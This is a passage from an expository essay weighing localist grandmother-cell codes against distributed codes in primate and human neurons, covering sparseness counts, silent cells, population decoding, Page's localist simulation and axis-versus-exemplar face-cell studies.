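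Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, avoided this problem by using data that Mormann and colleagues published in 2008, which list how many units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. The hippocampal data cover 1,194 units and an average of 97 pictures. The table compares the actual counts with the predictions of several models. The first three models are from Magyar and Collins, and their predictions are calculated from the paper's rounded estimates. The last is a simple alternative that the paper did not fit, in which sparseness varies smoothly across neurons.

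| Number of pictures that drove the unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units recorded** | 1,019 | 113 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| All units at 0.26% | 928 | 235 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| 21% of units at 1.3%, the rest never respond | 1,014 | 90 | 57 | 24 | 10 |
| 6% of units at 2.6%, 94% at 0.1% | 1,024 | 113 | 23 | 16 | 18 |
| Smooth variation around a mean of 0.26% | 1,019 | 107 | 37 | 16 | 15 |

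The model with one sparseness predicts twice as many units with a single response as the researchers found, and almost none with three or more. Magyar and Collins measured the misfit by squaring the difference between the actual and predicted counts, dividing by the predicted count, and summing over one to five responses. A correct model should score about 4 or less. The model with one sparseness scores 510, the version with unresponsive units 20, and the two-population model 2.3. The more responsive population makes up 7 percent of the hippocampal cells according to their abstract and 6 percent according to their detailed results. The two-population model also fits the entorhinal cortex, which supplies most of the hippocampus's input, but it fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly.

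If the pictures were random, this rules out a single shared sparseness quite convincingly, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of neuron. The smooth alternative, a gamma distribution with its shape parameter set to 0.18, scores about 1.8 with one fewer adjustable number. Half the neurons in it respond to less than 0.02 percent of things, or four out of 20,000, with no gap between them and the more responsive ones. Magyar and Collins say that their low figure is an average over very selective neurons, and that the data cannot separate populations with similar sparseness. The counts are therefore as consistent with a distributed code whose neurons vary a great deal as with the two populations that localists expect.

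Collins and Jin suggested using 500 pictures to test whether there are two populations of neurons or sparseness varies smoothly. Neurons that respond to 4 percent of pictures would each respond to about 20, while those in the very selective population would still respond to none or one. Two populations should leave a gap between these counts, whereas if sparseness varies smoothly, units should fall throughout that range. The 500 object pictures that Cao and colleagues used are not ideal for this test, because a neuron that favours one of the 50 categories would get several chances to respond.

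That problem affects the smaller picture sets too. All these models treat pictures as independent draws. If a neuron responds to a region of visually similar things, as Cao and colleagues found, a set that happens to include several of them will produce several responses from that neuron, while a neuron whose region the set misses will give none. Equally sparse neurons could then produce a spread of counts that looks like two populations. The size of each population may also depend on the subject of the pictures. Magyar and Collins suggest that some neurons that barely respond to famous people might respond much more readily to musical tunes, and vice versa.

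Chance responses are also a concern at such low levels. The very selective population in the hippocampus has about 1,120 units, each tested with 97 pictures, which gives roughly 109,000 opportunities to respond. In the model, about 99 of the units that responded to only one picture belong to this population. If random firing crossed the threshold once in a thousand opportunities, it would produce about 109 responses.

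At least some of the responses to a single picture must be real. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. A unit would seldom respond to both by chance. The remaining 228 may include units that responded by chance, units that respond to an image but not to a name, and units whose response to the name was too weak to detect.

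### Which neurons enter the average

The average sparseness depends heavily on which neurons a researcher includes. In the hippocampal data, 175 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to 1.8 percent of the pictures. Across all 1,194 units, the average is 0.26 percent. The range of 1 to 3 percent that Rey and colleagues give for neurons in this region matches the average for the responsive units only. Those units are a biased sample, because a neuron that responds to 2.6 percent of things has a 92 percent chance of responding to at least one of 97 pictures, while a neuron that responds to 0.1 percent has a 9 percent chance.

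Multi-units bias the estimate upwards. If a unit contains two neurons that each respond to a fraction *a* of things, the unit responds whenever either neuron does, so its sparseness is 1 − (1 − *a*)², or nearly 2*a* when *a* is small. Magyar and Collins repeated their calculation assuming that 34 percent of units contained one neuron and the rest contained two. They then estimated that 4 percent of hippocampal neurons each respond to 2.4 percent of things, and the other 96 percent each respond to 0.06 percent. With 20,000 familiar things, a neuron in the larger group would respond to 12 of them instead of 20.

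Neurons that the electrodes miss altogether may require a much larger correction. The counts above include unresponsive cells, which fire occasionally but never enough to cross the threshold, but leave out silent cells, which produce no detectable spikes during the whole session. Waydo and colleagues cite evidence that 120 to 140 neurons in a rat's hippocampus lie within range of a tetrode, a probe with four wires, whereas researchers usually identify only one to five units per electrode. They also mention that up to two in three cells found in anaesthetised rats may be silent when the animals are awake and moving.

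*K* is the number of neurons within range of the electrodes divided by the number detected. If the silent cells belong to the very selective population, the same few responses come from *K* times as many neurons, so the estimated sparseness of that population falls by a factor of *K*. The estimate of 2.4 percent for the other population barely changes, because those neurons nearly always respond to something, so the electrodes detect them. They do become a smaller share of the total.

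If two cells in three are silent, *K* is 3, and the estimate of 12 things per neuron falls to four. Magyar and Collins consider that *K* might be as high as 10, which would reduce the estimate to 1.2, very close to a strict grandmother-cell code. Collins and Jin estimated a *K* of about 30. With their own figures for the 2005 data, this means each neuron responds to about one thing in 100,000, which is selective enough for every person and object a patient knows to have a separate neuron.

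So the evidence against a one-to-one code could be compatible with it after all, if the silent cells are very selective neurons that respond to things the researchers did not show. Collins and Jin think it unreasonable to suppose that so many cells have no function, but a cell can have a function without representing a familiar thing. They describe a localist memory model in which some neurons are not allocated to any memory until the system learns something new. Those neurons would also be silent, and they should not be included in an estimate of how many things an allocated neuron represents.

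Counting the pictures that drive two or more units might reveal spare copies, meaning several neurons dedicated to the same person. If neurons respond independently, the fraction of such pictures should be about half the square of the fraction that drive at least one unit. In the data that Waydo and colleagues used, 16.4 of 88 pictures drove at least one unit, so the expected fraction is about 1.7 percent. The actual figure was 4.1 percent. Spare copies would produce such an excess, but so would neurons that share part of a distributed code. Collins and Jin offer a more mundane explanation: the number of units per session ranged from 18 to 74, and sessions with many units contribute disproportionately to the number of joint responses.

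### Sparseness does not give the number of concepts per neuron

Even an exact measurement of sparseness would not reveal how many things a neuron codes for. Suppose a person has *T* concepts in total, each neuron helps represent *c* of them, and a picture activates *m* concepts at once, because one thing can bring others to mind. The chance that any particular active concept is one of the neuron's own is *c*/*T*. With *m* active concepts the neuron gets *m* such chances, so as long as *m* and *c* are small compared with *T*,

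sparseness ≈ *m* × *c* / *T*.

Magyar and Collins illustrate this relation with a million concepts, including memories of individual events. With a sparseness of 0.06 percent, *m* × *c* is then 600. A picture might activate a single concept, with each neuron helping to represent 600, which is a distributed code. Or it might activate 600 concepts, with each neuron dedicated to one, which is a localist code. Any other pair of numbers with the same product, such as 20 active concepts and 30 per neuron, would give the same sparseness. A researcher who counts responses would expect the same average number in every case.

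If the total is 20,000 concepts, the product is only 12, not 600. A localist would then need to suppose that a picture of Jennifer Aniston activates about a dozen related concepts within a second, which is much easier to accept than 600, a number that may seem far-fetched. The total matters as much as the other two numbers, and nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. The estimate of 50 to 150 things has the same limitation. It is the number of things that drive a neuron, which equals the number of concepts the neuron helps represent only if each picture activates one concept.

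Counting responses also discards information about whether the pictures that drive a neuron are related to one another, and that information could separate the alternatives. Collins and Jin regard such a relation as the distinguishing feature of dedicated neurons in the most general sense, but admit that it can be hard to test.

The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren used the name chunk assemblies for a scheme between the two extremes. A fairly small group of neurons represents each concept, and each neuron belongs to several groups, but no neuron represents a feature of the concept, such as hair colour or the shape of a nose. In a session with only a hundred pictures, a neuron of this kind behaves much like one dedicated to a single person. Localism is the limiting case in which each neuron belongs to only one group.

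Describing a code by its sparseness, as Quian Quiroga and Kreiman suggested, can hide whether it is localist or distributed. A brain with one concept per neuron and 12 concepts active at once has the same sparseness as a brain with 12 concepts per neuron and one concept active at a time, but the first uses a localist code and the second a distributed one.

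## What decoding from groups of neurons shows

Decoding uses the strength of each response, which counting ignores. An experimenter first measures how strongly each of several neurons fires, on average, to each picture, then uses the neurons' activity during a single showing to work out which picture most probably caused it. Researchers have often taken successful decoding from a group of neurons as evidence that the brain uses a distributed code.

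### Fourteen neurons and twenty faces

Abbott, Rolls and Tovee made an influential version of this argument in *Representational Capacity of Face Coding in Monkeys* (1996). They analysed 14 neurons from a macaque's superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain where many neurons respond mainly to faces. The monkey had seen each of 20 human and monkey faces at least ten times.

Rolls, Treves and Tovee measured information in bits in *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Single neurons from these recordings provided 0.33 bits on average, and all 14 together provided 2.77. The researchers' decoder named the right face 14 percent of the time with one neuron and 67 percent with 14, compared with 5 percent by guessing. As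 neurons were added, information rose almost in a straight line at first, then more slowly as it approached the 4.3-bit maximum. The curve flattened sooner when the researchers repeated the analysis with only nine or four of the faces, so they attributed the slowdown to the small number of faces and not to neurons duplicating one another's information.

If every extra neuron adds the same number of bits *b*, then *N* neurons provide *bN* bits, which is enough to pick out one of 2ᵇᴺ faces. Abbott and colleagues extrapolated from the 20 real faces to larger simulated sets, and estimated that *N* neurons could distinguish about

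3 × 2⁰·⁴ᴺ

faces with 50 percent accuracy. That is 12 faces for five neurons, 48 for ten and 192 for fifteen. Because the capacity of a local code grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, they concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

### A localist network with the same result

Page tested this inference by building a network known to be localist and analysing it in the same way. The network learned 110 photographs of the faces of about 16 people, with seven expressions each. A standard statistical method had reduced each photograph from 10,000 pixels to 50 numbers, so each was a point in a 50-dimensional space, with similar photographs close together. The network had 50 input units and 110 classification units, one for each photograph. Each classification unit therefore stood for a person with one particular expression rather than for the person in general, but the argument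 works the same way in both cases.

When the network received a photograph, each classification unit got the input

*I* = 2 − (distance from the photograph shown to the unit's own photograph) + noise.

The unit for the photograph shown therefore got the largest input, about 2, and the others got less the further away their own photographs were. The units then competed. The activity *a* of each one changed over time according to

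d*a*/d*t* = −0.2*a* − 0.4*J* + *I* + noise,

where *J* is the activity of the strongest other unit. The first term makes activity leak away, and the second makes the units inhibit one another. The first unit to reach an activity of 1 identified the photograph. Page raised the noise until the network made mistakes, then lowered it until the network identified all 110 photographs correctly on every one of ten rounds.

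Page then decoded the photographs from the average activity of one to 14 units. For each photograph, Page left out the unit dedicated to it, because an experimenter who samples 14 neurons from a monkey's brain is very unlikely to pick one dedicated to a face in the test set.

The information again rose almost linearly and then flattened slightly. Each unit added between 0.23 and 0.4 bits, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for each of the monkey's neurons. The lower figures come from testing the decoder on data it had not been fitted to, and the higher ones from testing it on the data used to fit it. The number of photographs that could be told apart also grew exponentially, between 9 × 2⁰·²⁴ᴺ and 6.5 × 2⁰·⁴²ᴺ for N units. For 100 units, these formulas give between 150 million and more than 10 trillion faces, although the network has dedicated units for only 110.

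Page called the similarity "startling". The match in the shape of the curves is more important than the match in bits per unit, because Abbott and colleagues had treated near-linear growth as the mark of a distributed code. The number of bits per unit also depends heavily on the noise. As Page noted, a single unit would reveal the photograph almost perfectly if there were no noise. Page chose the noise level without trying to fit the monkey data, but a quieter network would have identified the photographs just as well and given more bits per unit.

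### How units for other faces identify a face

In Page's decoder, each unit's activity is a noisy measure of how far the photograph on display is from the unit's own photograph. Several such distances together narrow down which photograph is on display, much as a hiker can find their position on a map from the distances to three church towers without being at any of them. This extends the example of the great-aunt's cell to many cells and many faces.

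Near-linear growth in information therefore shows that neurons respond differently from one another, but not whether any of them is dedicated to a face. Rolls and colleagues had noted that if the neurons in a distributed code all responded alike, adding more of them would provide little new information. But units dedicated to different faces also respond differently from one another, provided each unit's response varies with how closely the face shown resembles the one it is dedicated to.

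The recordings are very strong evidence against the view that these 14 neurons are all-or-nothing grandmother cells. If each had been silent except when the monkey saw one particular face, most would have provided no information about the 20 faces. The recordings are little or no evidence against Page's kind of localism. Page concludes that data which both codes predict equally well favour neither, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. The simulation removes the reason for thinking that the ratio strongly favours a distributed code, but it doesn't establish that the ratio is exactly 1, since both kinds of code can produce other curves with different settings.

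The simulation also shows that an experimenter can decode a photograph's identity from units that don't code for it. Page's network identifies a photograph when one particular unit reaches an activity of 1. The experimenter's decoder identifies the same photograph from 14 other units, none of which codes for it. Without the dedicated unit, the decoder would still work, but the network could no longer identify that photograph. To find out whether a brain uses the information that a decoder finds, experimenters have to interfere with the neurons.

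### The Treves-Rolls index

Trehub, in *Sparse Coding of Faces in a Neuronal Model*, observed that the belief in population codes for faces rested mainly on single cells being broadly tuned. The usual measure of this breadth is the Treves-Rolls index, which Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, applied to face neurons. If a neuron fires at the rate *r*ₛ to each picture *s* in a set of *S* pictures, the index is

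*a* = (Σ*r*ₛ / *S*)² / (Σ*r*ₛ² / *S*),

or the square of the average rate divided by the average of the squared rates. A neuron that fires equally to everything scores 1. A neuron that fires to one picture in ten and is otherwise silent scores 0.1.

Now suppose the selective neuron also has a background rate of 5 spikes a second, and the one picture it responds to raises this to 15. The average rate over ten pictures is 6, the average squared rate is 45, and the index is 36/45 = 0.8. The background firing has raised the index from 0.1 to 0.8, even though the neuron still responds to only one picture.

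Rolls and Tovee found an average sparseness of 0.65 over 68 pictures, 23 of them faces. After they subtracted each neuron's background rate, the average was 0.33 over all the pictures and 0.60 over the faces alone. They preferred the unsubtracted figure because later neurons receive all the spikes, not just those above the background rate. That is a good reason to use it for calculating how many memories a network can store, but a poor one for deciding whether a neuron has one favourite picture.

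Page's localist network scored 0.85, although Rolls had treated values above about 0.6 as a sign of a very distributed code. On another index, which runs from 1 for an all-or-nothing grandmother cell to −1 for a unit that responds fully to everything, the network averaged −0.23. Page called such measures "technically useless" for telling whether a code is localist. They describe how broadly neurons respond, but Page's definition of localism doesn't limit how broadly a neuron can respond.

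### Rolls's case for distributed coding

Besides the growth of information, Rolls points to the distribution of firing rates. An all-or-nothing grandmother cell would have two typical firing rates, zero for nearly everything and a high rate for one person. The neurons in the monkeys' temporal cortex instead fired fast to a few pictures, at a moderate rate to more, and slowly to many. When pooled, their firing rates closely followed an exponential distribution, which has a Treves-Rolls index of 0.5. Rolls found graded responses in other areas too. The index averaged about 0.75 for neurons in the taste cortex, 0.81 in the amygdala, and 0.34 for hippocampal neurons that respond to the place a monkey is looking at.

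Page's simulation doesn't reproduce this distribution. An index of 0.85 means that the standard deviation of a unit's activity across pictures is about 42 percent of its average, whereas in an exponential distribution the two are equal. The real neurons were therefore more selective than Page's dedicated units. The mismatch is a fault of this model and not of localism, because a localist could easily make the units' activity fall off more steeply with distance. But a localist model of these neurons ought to fit both their firing rates and the information they carry.

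Rolls also points out that none of the neurons had an index near 0.015, the value expected of a neuron that fires to only one of the 68 pictures. But the researchers had selected neurons that responded to faces in their test set, and at least ten times as many neurons in the area responded to none of the pictures. Rolls concedes that some of these unresponsive neurons might respond to just one thing "if it could ever be found", but thinks it unlikely, partly because the distributed code already works so well.

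Most of the advantages that Rolls claims for distributed codes depend on later neurons decoding them with a dot product, or weighted sum of their inputs. The recordings suggest that this would work, since a decoder limited to dot products was right 66 percent of the time, nearly as often as the best decoder, and extracted 83 percent as much information as that decoder did. Rolls also claims that distributed codes allow a whole pattern to be recalled from part of it and resist noise in single neurons.

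Page replies that adding up weighted inputs is exactly what a dedicated unit in a classification layer does. The distance calculation in the simulation is closely related, because

(distance between *x* and *f*)² = |*x*|² + |*f*|² − 2*x*·*f*,

where *x* is the face shown, *f* is the unit's own face and *x*·*f* is the weighted sum. If all the face patterns have the same length, the unit with the largest weighted sum is also the one whose face is nearest. Dedicated units would therefore share in these advantages. They can also complete patterns, since half a face may still be nearer to its own unit's face than to any other.

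The speed of readout is a harder test for a localist. In recordings of responses to four faces, 50 milliseconds of a neuron's firing contained 84 percent of the information available in 400 milliseconds, and 20 milliseconds contained 65 percent. Rolls argues that a distributed code can be read quickly because many neurons each contribute a spike or two, whereas a later neuron that depended on one grandmother cell would have to wait for several spikes. A neuron firing at 50 spikes a second produces on average only one spike in 20 milliseconds. But a thousand neurons dedicated to the same face would produce about a thousand spikes in that time, and averaging across them would remove much of the noise if their random variations were independent. The remaining advantage of a distributed code is that it doesn't need these copies.

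### Recordings that could separate the codes

Researchers can't compile a complete table of responses, so a more practical approach is to vary one face gradually and measure how a neuron's response changes. A neuron dedicated to that face should respond most strongly to it and less as the face changes in any direction. In another kind of code, each neuron's response keeps rising along one axis, such as from narrow to wide faces, and doesn't depend on anything else about the face.

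The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* reports evidence for the second kind. In 2017, Doris Tsao and colleagues reconstructed the faces that macaques were looking at from the activity of 205 neurons. They concluded that each neuron measured a different axis along which faces vary, and that the neurons' combined activity identified the face. In this distributed code, no neuron responds most strongly to one particular face, and the code is harder to reconcile with Page's model than the 1996 results are.

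Distinguishing the two shapes requires testing faces close to the peak. Suppose a face is a distance of 1 from the face a localist unit stands for. Moving it 0.2 towards that face raises the unit's input by 0.2. Moving it 0.2 sideways changes the distance to √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, so the input falls by only 0.02. At this distance, the unit seems to measure one axis and ignore everything else. At the peak, a step of 0.2 in any direction lowers the input by 0.2. Researchers should therefore use faces the animal knows well and follow each neuron's preferred direction far enough to see whether the response eventually falls.

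Page's favourite positive evidence comes from an experiment of this kind. In 1994, Sakai, Naya and Miyashita taught monkeys to associate pairs of visual patterns that the researchers could alter gradually. Some neurons in the temporal cortex preferred the patterns of one learned pair, and their responses fell as the patterns departed from the learned versions. Page argues that a thoroughly distributed model does not predict this. The result counts against neurons that simply measure position along an axis. It is weaker evidence against a sparse distributed code, because a neuron in such a code could have separate peaks at several learned things, and these neurons already responded to both patterns in a pair.

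### Decoding categories from the human hippocampus

Researchers still commonly infer distributed coding from decoding. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (She, Moore et al., 2025) reports recordings from 721 neurons in 24 epilepsy patients. Patients saw a picture of an animal, building, plant, tool or vehicle, and a few seconds later picked it out from several others. The researchers trained a decoder to recognise the category from the timing of the neurons' spikes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its average scores for the five categories ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. For activity from before the picture appeared, the scores were 0.06 or less.

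The decoding is convincing evidence that the neurons' activity carried information about the categories. She et al. also concluded that the hippocampus encodes categories "in a distributed manner", because the decoder gave a non-zero weight to about 70 to 80 percent of the neurons.

A localist code could produce the same result. Suppose five units are each dedicated to one category (animals, buildings, plants, tools or vehicles) and fire on 60 percent of trials with their own category and 10 percent of trials with any other. The building unit then fires on 10 percent of animal trials but on an average of 22.5 percent of the others, so its firing cuts the odds that the picture shows an animal by more than half. The same is true of the plant, tool and vehicle units. A good decoder for animals will therefore give a positive weight to the animal unit and negative weights to the other four, even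 though each unit is dedicated to one category.

The same applies if the neurons are dedicated to individual things. A neuron for dogs would help to detect animals, and a neuron for hammers would help to rule them out. So the figure of 70 to 80 percent is compatible with the much lower estimate by Waydo and colleagues, that a neuron in this region responds to less than 1 percent of things. They counted only strong increases in firing, whereas a decoder can use any reliable difference, including a weak one or one that lasts a fraction of a second. Some of the non-zero weights may also reflect chance, because the decoder had thousands of features to choose from and only about 150 trials per patient. Comparing the share of non-zero weights with the share in shuffled data would help to show how many are due to chance.

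She et al. raise the possibility that the neurons represent detailed visual features, which can be used to decode the category. Animals tend to share features that buildings lack, so decoding could succeed even if no single neuron or pattern of neurons in the hippocampus stood for "animal".

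## Stating the code before the recording

Localists and defenders of distributed codes have mostly explained a neuron's response to a second person after researchers found it. If a neuron fires to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, a localist can say that the two women are similar or associated, and a defender of distributed codes can say that the neuron helps represent both. A second response can test these views only if both sides say beforehand which responses they expect and how often.

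### What a prediction depends on

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Scientists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with other assumptions, for example about their instruments. If the prediction fails, they know only that at least one of these is false. The hypothesis that a patient has a neuron dedicated to Jennifer Aniston predicts nothing about a recording without further assumptions, such as that the neuron is within reach of the electrodes, that the patient knows who Aniston is, and that spike sorting has isolated a single neuron. If the prediction fails, a localist can reject any of these assumptions and keep the hypothesis. Barwich, writing about the history of grandmother cells, similarly argues that negative results need not prove a model wrong.

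Popper accepted that scientists can always save a theory in this way, but proposed that they add a new assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Observers then knew where to point their telescopes, and in 1846 they found Neptune. If a localist explains a failed search by saying only that the dedicated neurons are somewhere else, researchers have no new place to look. Naming the region would turn the explanation into a prediction that they could test by recording there.

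### Six decisions

Most of the assumptions that people adjust afterwards fall under six headings. The examples in the table are invented.

| What to settle beforehand | Example | What someone could otherwise say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The entity set | Individual people, not casts or professions | The neuron stands for whatever its preferred people have in common |
| Which things are familiar | People the patient can name from a photograph | The person without a neuron was never really familiar |
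| The units that should carry the code | Well-isolated single neurons in the hippocampus | The dedicated neurons are elsewhere |
| The response measure and threshold | Spikes from 200 to 800 milliseconds, averaged over 20 showings, at least five standard deviations above background | The second response was noise, or came too late to count |
| The second responses allowed | Weaker responses to people whom the patient rates as associated, or whom a face network scores as alike | The second person resembles the first in some way that nobody measured |
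| The readout | The brain recognises the person when firing passes 80 percent of the neuron's maximum | Later neurons ignore the second response |

The readout determines how strong a second response can be before it counts against localism. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes to Aniston and nine to Kudrow. With the threshold in the table, the brain would mistake Kudrow for Aniston, so the neuron can't be a working Aniston detector. If the brain instead goes by the most active neuron, the nine spikes cause no error as long as Kudrow's own neuron fires ten. A localist who chooses between these readouts after seeing the recording can still call the neuron an Aniston detector, whatever the recording shows.

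Plaut and McClelland complained that Bowers had hardly worked out his localist account, which they discussed "to the extent that it is articulated at all". Specifying these six things would answer much of that complaint. Defenders of distributed codes have to specify them too, and also state the smallest number of things they expect a neuron to respond to.

### An invented test

Suppose a localist predicts that a dedicated neuron will respond to 2 percent of the things unrelated to the one it stands for, perhaps because of likenesses too slight for anyone to rate. A defender of distributed codes predicts 5 percent. Both figures are invented, and so is the experiment, in which researchers show one neuron 100 unrelated things. If the neuron responds to *k* of them, and the responses are independent of one another, the likelihood ratio in favour of the distributed code is

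(0.05/0.02)ᵏ × (0.95/0.98)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

The first part grows with every response, and the second part shrinks with every failure to respond. Eight responses give a ratio of 1,526 × 0.057, or about 87 to 1 in favour of the distributed code. One response gives 2.5 × 0.046, or about 0.115, which is about 9 to 1 in favour of the localist code. Three responses favour the localist code by 1.3 to 1, and four favour the distributed code by 2 to 1.

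Even eight responses would not falsify the localist prediction, since a neuron with a true response rate of 2 percent would respond eight or more times in about one in a thousand such experiments. But the result could still substantially weaken the case for either code.

If the localist chooses the rate after seeing the result, no result can count against localism, because some rate will always fit the number of responses at least as well as 5 percent does. If the neuron responds to eight things, the localist can say that dedicated neurons respond to 8 percent of unrelated things. Eight responses are 2.2 times as probable at 8 percent as at 5 percent, so evidence of 87 to 1 against localism becomes weak evidence for it. If the neuron responds to one thing, the localist can choose 1 percent, and the result favours localism by about 12 to 1.

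A localist who doesn't know the rate can say so in advance, for instance by treating every rate from 0 to 10 percent as equally likely. This vaguer prediction is less likely to fail badly, but a favourable result also supports it less. One response would favour localism by only about 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, because the localist has spread the prediction over many results that didn't occur. Eight responses would favour neither side.

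The other decisions change the figures too. If noise also crosses the threshold for 1 percent of the pictures, eight responses favour the distributed code by about 14 to 1 instead of 87 to 1, because noise produces second responses under both codes.

The choice of units matters even more. Suppose localists expect half the recorded neurons to be shared and to respond to 5 percent of unrelated things, the rate a distributed code predicts for all of them. A neuron with eight responses is then probably one of the shared half, and it favours the distributed code by slightly less than 2 to 1. The 87 to 1 ratio applies only to the claim that this particular neuron is dedicated. Researchers would need many neurons to test the claim about the region. If ten chosen at random each gave eight responses, the ratio would be about 900 to 1.

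### Faces the monkeys did not know

Doris Tsao's group reconstructed faces from the activity of macaque neurons, and also used those neurons to compare two codes with unusual care. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao described each of 200 photographs of human faces with 50 numbers, 25 for the shape of the face and 25 for its appearance once differences in shape had been removed. They then generated 2,000 new faces from the same 50-dimensional space and showed each to the monkeys three to five times.

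One study compared an axis code with an exemplar code. In an axis code, a cell's firing depends only on a face's position along one direction. In an exemplar code, it depends on how close the face is to one particular face, the exemplar. If a face changes at right angles to the cell's preferred direction, the firing should stay the same in an axis code, but in an exemplar code it should peak at one point and decrease on either side.

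To check that they could detect such a peak, Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar cells that were as noisy and as selective as the real ones. The simulated cells had clear peaks, but the real cells in the anterior medial face patch, which Chang and Tsao regard as the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain, responded almost equally to all the faces along these directions. They also fitted both codes to the responses of 32 cells to 1,900 faces, then predicted the responses to 100 other faces. The axis code explained 57 percent of the variation and the exemplar code 42 percent. Noise in the cells' responses limited any prediction to about 71 percent.

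Their strongest test came closest to the procedure in the invented example. While still recording from a cell, they worked out its axis and generated new faces that differed mainly at right angles to it. Under the axis code, these faces should produce the same response even though they looked very different, and they did. If the response had peaked for faces in the middle of the range, that would have counted against the axis code.

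The result also suggests another reason why a neuron might seem to respond to unrelated things. Some cells in the anterior medial patch fire to only a few faces, often with no obvious resemblance, and researchers had compared these cells to the Aniston neuron. Chang and Tsao explain that such a cell fires only to faces near one end of its axis, and that two faces near that end can differ in every other direction. An experimenter who judged likeness by eye would call the faces unrelated, although the cell responds to a single property that they share.

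They concluded that face cells do not encode the identities of particular people. Bowers and colleagues' objection to tests with unfamiliar faces applies here, because the monkeys had never seen the faces used in the experiment. Bowers compares the experiment to searching a human brain for a neuron dedicated to an unfamiliar monkey.

By Popper's rule, this is a legitimate objection rather than a rescue, because Bowers wrote in 2009, eight years before the experiment, that the theory applied only to familiar things. The restriction also leads to a new prediction, that cells should have peaks at faces the animal knows. The objection would become a rescue if localists later called every face without a dedicated cell unfamiliar.

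The objection is stronger against the conclusion than against the comparison of the two codes. A cell dedicated to the monkey's keeper, like the great-aunt's cell in Page's example, should respond to unfamiliar human faces according to how much they look like the keeper, and these responses should reveal a peak. Chang and Tsao's fitting procedure could have found that peak even if they never showed the keeper's face, because it could place the exemplar anywhere up to twice as far from the average face as real faces typically are. But it might have missed a cell dedicated to another monkey. A monkey's face may be so different from all human faces that the cell's responses to them fall far from its peak, where tuning to an exemplar is hard to distinguish from tuning to an axis.

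Researchers also use the word "exemplar" for models that make different predictions. Chang and Tsao's exemplar cells respond in a graded way to every face near the exemplar. Cao et al. (2025) describe an exemplar-based model in which highly selective neurons respond to a person across different images. A broadly tuned cell that responds most strongly to the keeper's face would support the first model but not the second.

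Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the same experiment, complained that Chang and Tsao never stated a null hypothesis, a result that would have shown the method to fail. They asked whether face cells would have looked any different if the researchers had built the 50-dimensional space from pictures of round fruit. The complaint is partly unfair, because the simulated exemplar cells showed what a failure of the axis code would look like. But those simulations couldn't test whether the cells help a monkey recognise anyone. Rossion and Taubert doubted that they do, since laboratory monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell even other monkeys' faces apart. Using familiar faces may therefore not be enough for Bowers's purposes, and researchers may also have to show that the animal can identify them.

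### Faces the monkeys knew

Tsao's group later recorded responses to familiar faces. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that researchers had until then examined the axis code only with unfamiliar ones. The group used 36 familiar monkey faces mixed with 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Some of the familiar faces belonged to animals the subjects met every day, and the subjects had seen the others daily in pictures and videos for at least a month.

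They also checked familiarity without relying on the neurons, as the second decision in the table requires. The monkeys looked longer at an unfamiliar face than at a familiar one shown beside it, and they did better with familiar faces in a face identification test.

At first, cells in the anterior medial patch used the same axis for familiar and unfamiliar faces. About 105 milliseconds after a face appeared, the axis for familiar faces began to diverge. Among familiar faces, the cells often responded most strongly to those in the middle of the original axis instead of at its end. The same change happened later in a second face patch, in the perirhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, but it was not clear in a third patch.

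Bowers was therefore right that familiarity might matter, and a claim about face cells in general can't rest on responses to unfamiliar faces alone. The strong responses in the middle of the axis could come from a neuron dedicated to a familiar face in that position, as a localist might argue, but a new axis for familiar faces would also produce them. She and colleagues found that axes fitted to the familiar faces explained the responses to those faces as well as axes fitted to 36 unfamiliar faces explained the responses to unfamiliar ones.

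This slightly favours another distributed code. The researchers compared axes with each other, not with an exemplar code. They fitted each axis's 20 weights and constant to only 36 faces, which leaves little information for distinguishing an axis from a broad peak. A localist could now predict that, more than 105 milliseconds after a familiar face appears, some cells should respond less if the researchers alter that face in any direction. If altering it in one direction always increased the response, the cells would not be dedicated to the faces the monkey knows.

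The recordings also show why researchers need to choose the response measure before they record. In one experiment, with 34 familiar and 16 unfamiliar stimuli, familiar ones produced weaker responses on average. In the experiment with 36 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar faces, familiar ones produced stronger responses. The results probably differed because familiar faces were rarer, and so less expected, in the second experiment. A localist who had predicted only that familiar faces would produce more firing could have cited the second experiment as a success and ignored the first.

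The time window matters even for unfamiliar faces. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded responses to 1,525 human faces and 1,392 objects. At first, face cells used much the same axis for faces as for objects, which suits detecting faces. After about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces reversed along the main dimensions in roughly 60 percent of the cells. The responses also became sparser, and the cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces. The switch took less than 20 milliseconds.

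A cell could thus respond most to one set of faces early and to a different set late. Chang and Tsao had decoded faces from all the spikes between 50 and 300 milliseconds, which combines the two stages. Choosing the window after the recording can make a cell look more or less selective, or change which face it appears to respond to most. Localists who believe that identification happens late should therefore specify a late window in advance and accept the result.

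### Patterns the monkeys had learned

Page's favourite positive evidence came closer to testing responses to familiar things. In this 1994 experiment, Sakai, Naya and Miyashita gradually altered patterns that monkeys had learned. They asked whether repeated exposure to a picture would produce neurons tuned to that form. Because the monkeys had been trained on the original patterns, the researchers knew which patterns were familiar without having to infer it from the neurons.

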